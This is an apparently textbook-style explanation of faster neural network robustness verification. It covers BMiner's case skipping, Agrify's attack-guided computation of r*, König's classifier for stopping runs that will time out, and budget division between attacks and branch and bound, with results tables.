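To prove a robust instance faster at a fixed ε, a verifier needs tighter bounds, fewer cases or less work per case. BMiner, introduced by Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, reduces the work by skipping cases that are unlikely to close. Plain branch and bound computes a bound after every split, whereas BMiner makes several splits at once and computes only the bound at the end. If that bound is positive, BMiner goes back to find the earliest case on that path that closes.

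In the twenty-pair network at ε = 0.2, every path closes at the thirteenth split. Plain branch and bound computes 14 bounds along a path, one before any split and one after each. A search that tries depths 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, then 12, 14 and 13, computes nine. A second version of BMiner estimates the depth at which the bound will become positive from how fast it has been rising.

The method assumes that bounds rise with every split. α,β-CROWN does not guarantee this, because it computes new slopes for each case. However, Ren and colleagues found that bounds never fell on at least 97% of paths in four of five networks and on 72% in the fifth.

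On 500 MNIST and CIFAR-10 instances, BMiner reduced the average time by 17% to 30%, depending on the network, with a maximum reduction of 44.7%. Skipping cases cannot bring the huge gains seen on violated instances, because the program must still bound just over half of the cases. Each split turns one case into two, so a proof with 8,192 closed cases has 8,191 earlier ones that did not close. A program that skipped all the earlier cases would still have to bound the 8,192 closed ones.

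### Using an attack to compute r*

Attacks help more in finding r* than in deciding whether an instance is robust at a fixed ε. Once an attack finds a counterexample at distance d, the nearest one can be no farther away, so the solver can ignore inputs beyond d. But when the solver is checking robustness at ε = 0.048, a counterexample at 0.052 doesn't narrow the search, which is already limited to inputs within 0.048.

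*Attack-Guided Efficient Robustness Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea in a program called Agrify. Agrify runs PGD, then computes the range of every neuron within the distance of the nearest counterexample PGD found. A mixed-integer solver then finds the nearest counterexample that exists. A shorter distance leaves fewer unstable neurons, so the solver needs fewer on/off switches. For example, the first-layer neuron described earlier is stable up to a distance of 0.05, so if PGD finds a counterexample at 0.045, the solver needs no switch for that neuron.

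Zhu and colleagues tested the first 100 MNIST test images at ε = 15/255 on four networks. The table gives the total times. Venus is a complete verifier that stops once it finds any counterexample within ε.

| Network | Violated / robust | Agrify | MIPVerify | Venus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 ReLUs | 96 / 3 | 203 s | 1,452 s | 50 s |
| 60 ReLUs | 87 / 12 | 566 s | 2,262 s | 67 s |
| 1,024 ReLUs | 83 / 15 | 24,731 s | 69,054 s | 5,032 s |
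| 500 ReLUs, trained for robustness | 4 / 94 | 1,028 s | 36,495 s | 36,377 s |

The paper claims speed-ups of up to 69 times, but the largest ratio between these totals is about 35. On the first three networks, where most pictures have counterexamples, Agrify was 3 to 7 times as fast as MIPVerify. Venus was faster still, but it had an easier task. Its counterexamples lay at the full distance of 15/255, and some failed a second check because of rounding.

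The large gain in the last row cannot come from the attack. For the 94 robust pictures, every counterexample is farther away than the limit of 15/255, so the attack cannot shrink the ball below that limit. Much of the saving could come from either Agrify's faster method of computing neuron ranges or its default of looking only for counterexamples in the class with the second-highest score. Because of that default, a verdict of "robust" may cover only one wrong class, although Agrify's counts agreed with MIPVerify's on all four networks.

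An attack also shortens a bisection search for r* by lowering the search's upper limit. With a grid step of 0.002, a search from 0 to 0.4 needs about eight queries. If an attack has found a counterexample at 0.052, the search needs only about five, none at a radius far above r*. The verifier must still complete the slow proof just below r*.

### Stopping runs that will time out

Many runs end without an answer, and stopping them early would save most of their computing time. König trained classifiers to predict these runs for α,β-CROWN, VeriNet and Oval, with a limit of 600 seconds per instance. Every 10 seconds, a random forest (a vote among 200 decision trees) estimates whether the run will time out. If it predicts a timeout with more than 99% confidence, the program stops the run and records "unknown".

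Some of the features describe the instance before branching starts:

- the ordinary margin at the original picture
- the lowest margin that the attack found
- the first lower bound and the tightened one
- the number of unstable neurons

Others describe the progress of the search, including the number of cases, the share already closed, the depth of the tree, the current bounds and the time the latest batch took.

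König tested this on eleven sets of MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet instances, though not every verifier could run every set. On average, the verifiers needed 36% of their original time. In total, across all three verifiers, early stopping lost 41 of 13,348 solved instances, or 0.3%.

| Instances, with α,β-CROWN | Original time | With early stopping | Solved before | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
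| Vision transformer | 41.9 h | 2.0 h | 251 of 500 | 0 |
| Oval21 | 50.5 h | 7.6 h | 210 of 500 | 3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.7 h | 5.1 h | 361 of 500 | 1 |
| MNIST, five layers | 31.4 h | 22.0 h | 868 of 960 | 0 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 1.3 h | 1.0 h | 979 of 980 | 10 |

In the last row, the classifier had almost no time-outs to learn from and stopped ten runs that would have succeeded. The overall loss of 0.3% looks small partly because many runs finish within the first 10 seconds, before the classifier makes any prediction. Among solvable instances that ran longer, it wrongly stopped 5% on average, and 53% in the worst combination of verifier and benchmark.

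The savings do not account for the computation needed for training. König simulated the method on completed runs, using four-fifths of each set to train a classifier for the remaining fifth. Someone with a new network would first have to run many instances to the full limit. The method is therefore most useful for large sets of similar instances.

A predicted time-out, like a real one, does not show whether ε is above or below r*, even though the prediction uses the attack's lowest margin and the verifier's lower bound as features.

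### Dividing a fixed budget

A tool should run an attack first because it takes little compute, but repeating the attack quickly becomes less useful with each failure. Suppose half the instances in a group are violated, and an attack finds an existing counterexample in 80% of runs. The first run settles 40% of the group. Only one in six of the remaining instances is violated, so a second run settles 13% of them, and a third settles about 3% of those still left. If branch and bound could settle 5% of the remaining instances in the same time, the tool should switch to it after two attacks. In practice it should often switch sooner, because an attack that has failed once due to a misleading gradient will probably fail again.

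The right time limit for branch and bound depends on how long the solved runs take. In König's vision transformer set, 249 time-outs of ten minutes each account for 41.5 of the 41.9 hours. The 251 solved instances took about five seconds each on average, and at most 21 of them can have taken more than a minute. A one-minute limit would have reduced the total to under five hours. On the five-layer MNIST network, though, the solved instances took over a minute on average, so the same limit would have lost many proofs.

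A sensible schedule therefore starts with a short attack and the fast bounds on every instance, then briefly runs branch and bound on those still unresolved. The program can spend the remaining time on the runs whose bounds are still improving. If the aim is to certify as many pictures as possible at one ε, nearly all of that time should go to proofs, because finding more counterexamples does not certify any pictures.

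To narrow the verification gap, the best division of effort between the attack and the verifier depends on which one's limit is farther from r*. In the invented example, the gap runs from 0.025 to 0.052 and r* is 0.050, so a perfect attack would reduce the gap by 0.002 and a perfect verifier would reduce it by 0.025. On a network with hidden counterexamples like those of Zhou and colleagues, the attack's limit could instead be far too high. Since r* is unknown in practice, the program can run an attack and a verifier at the same time on the radius midway between the limits, and stop both as soon as either gives an answer.
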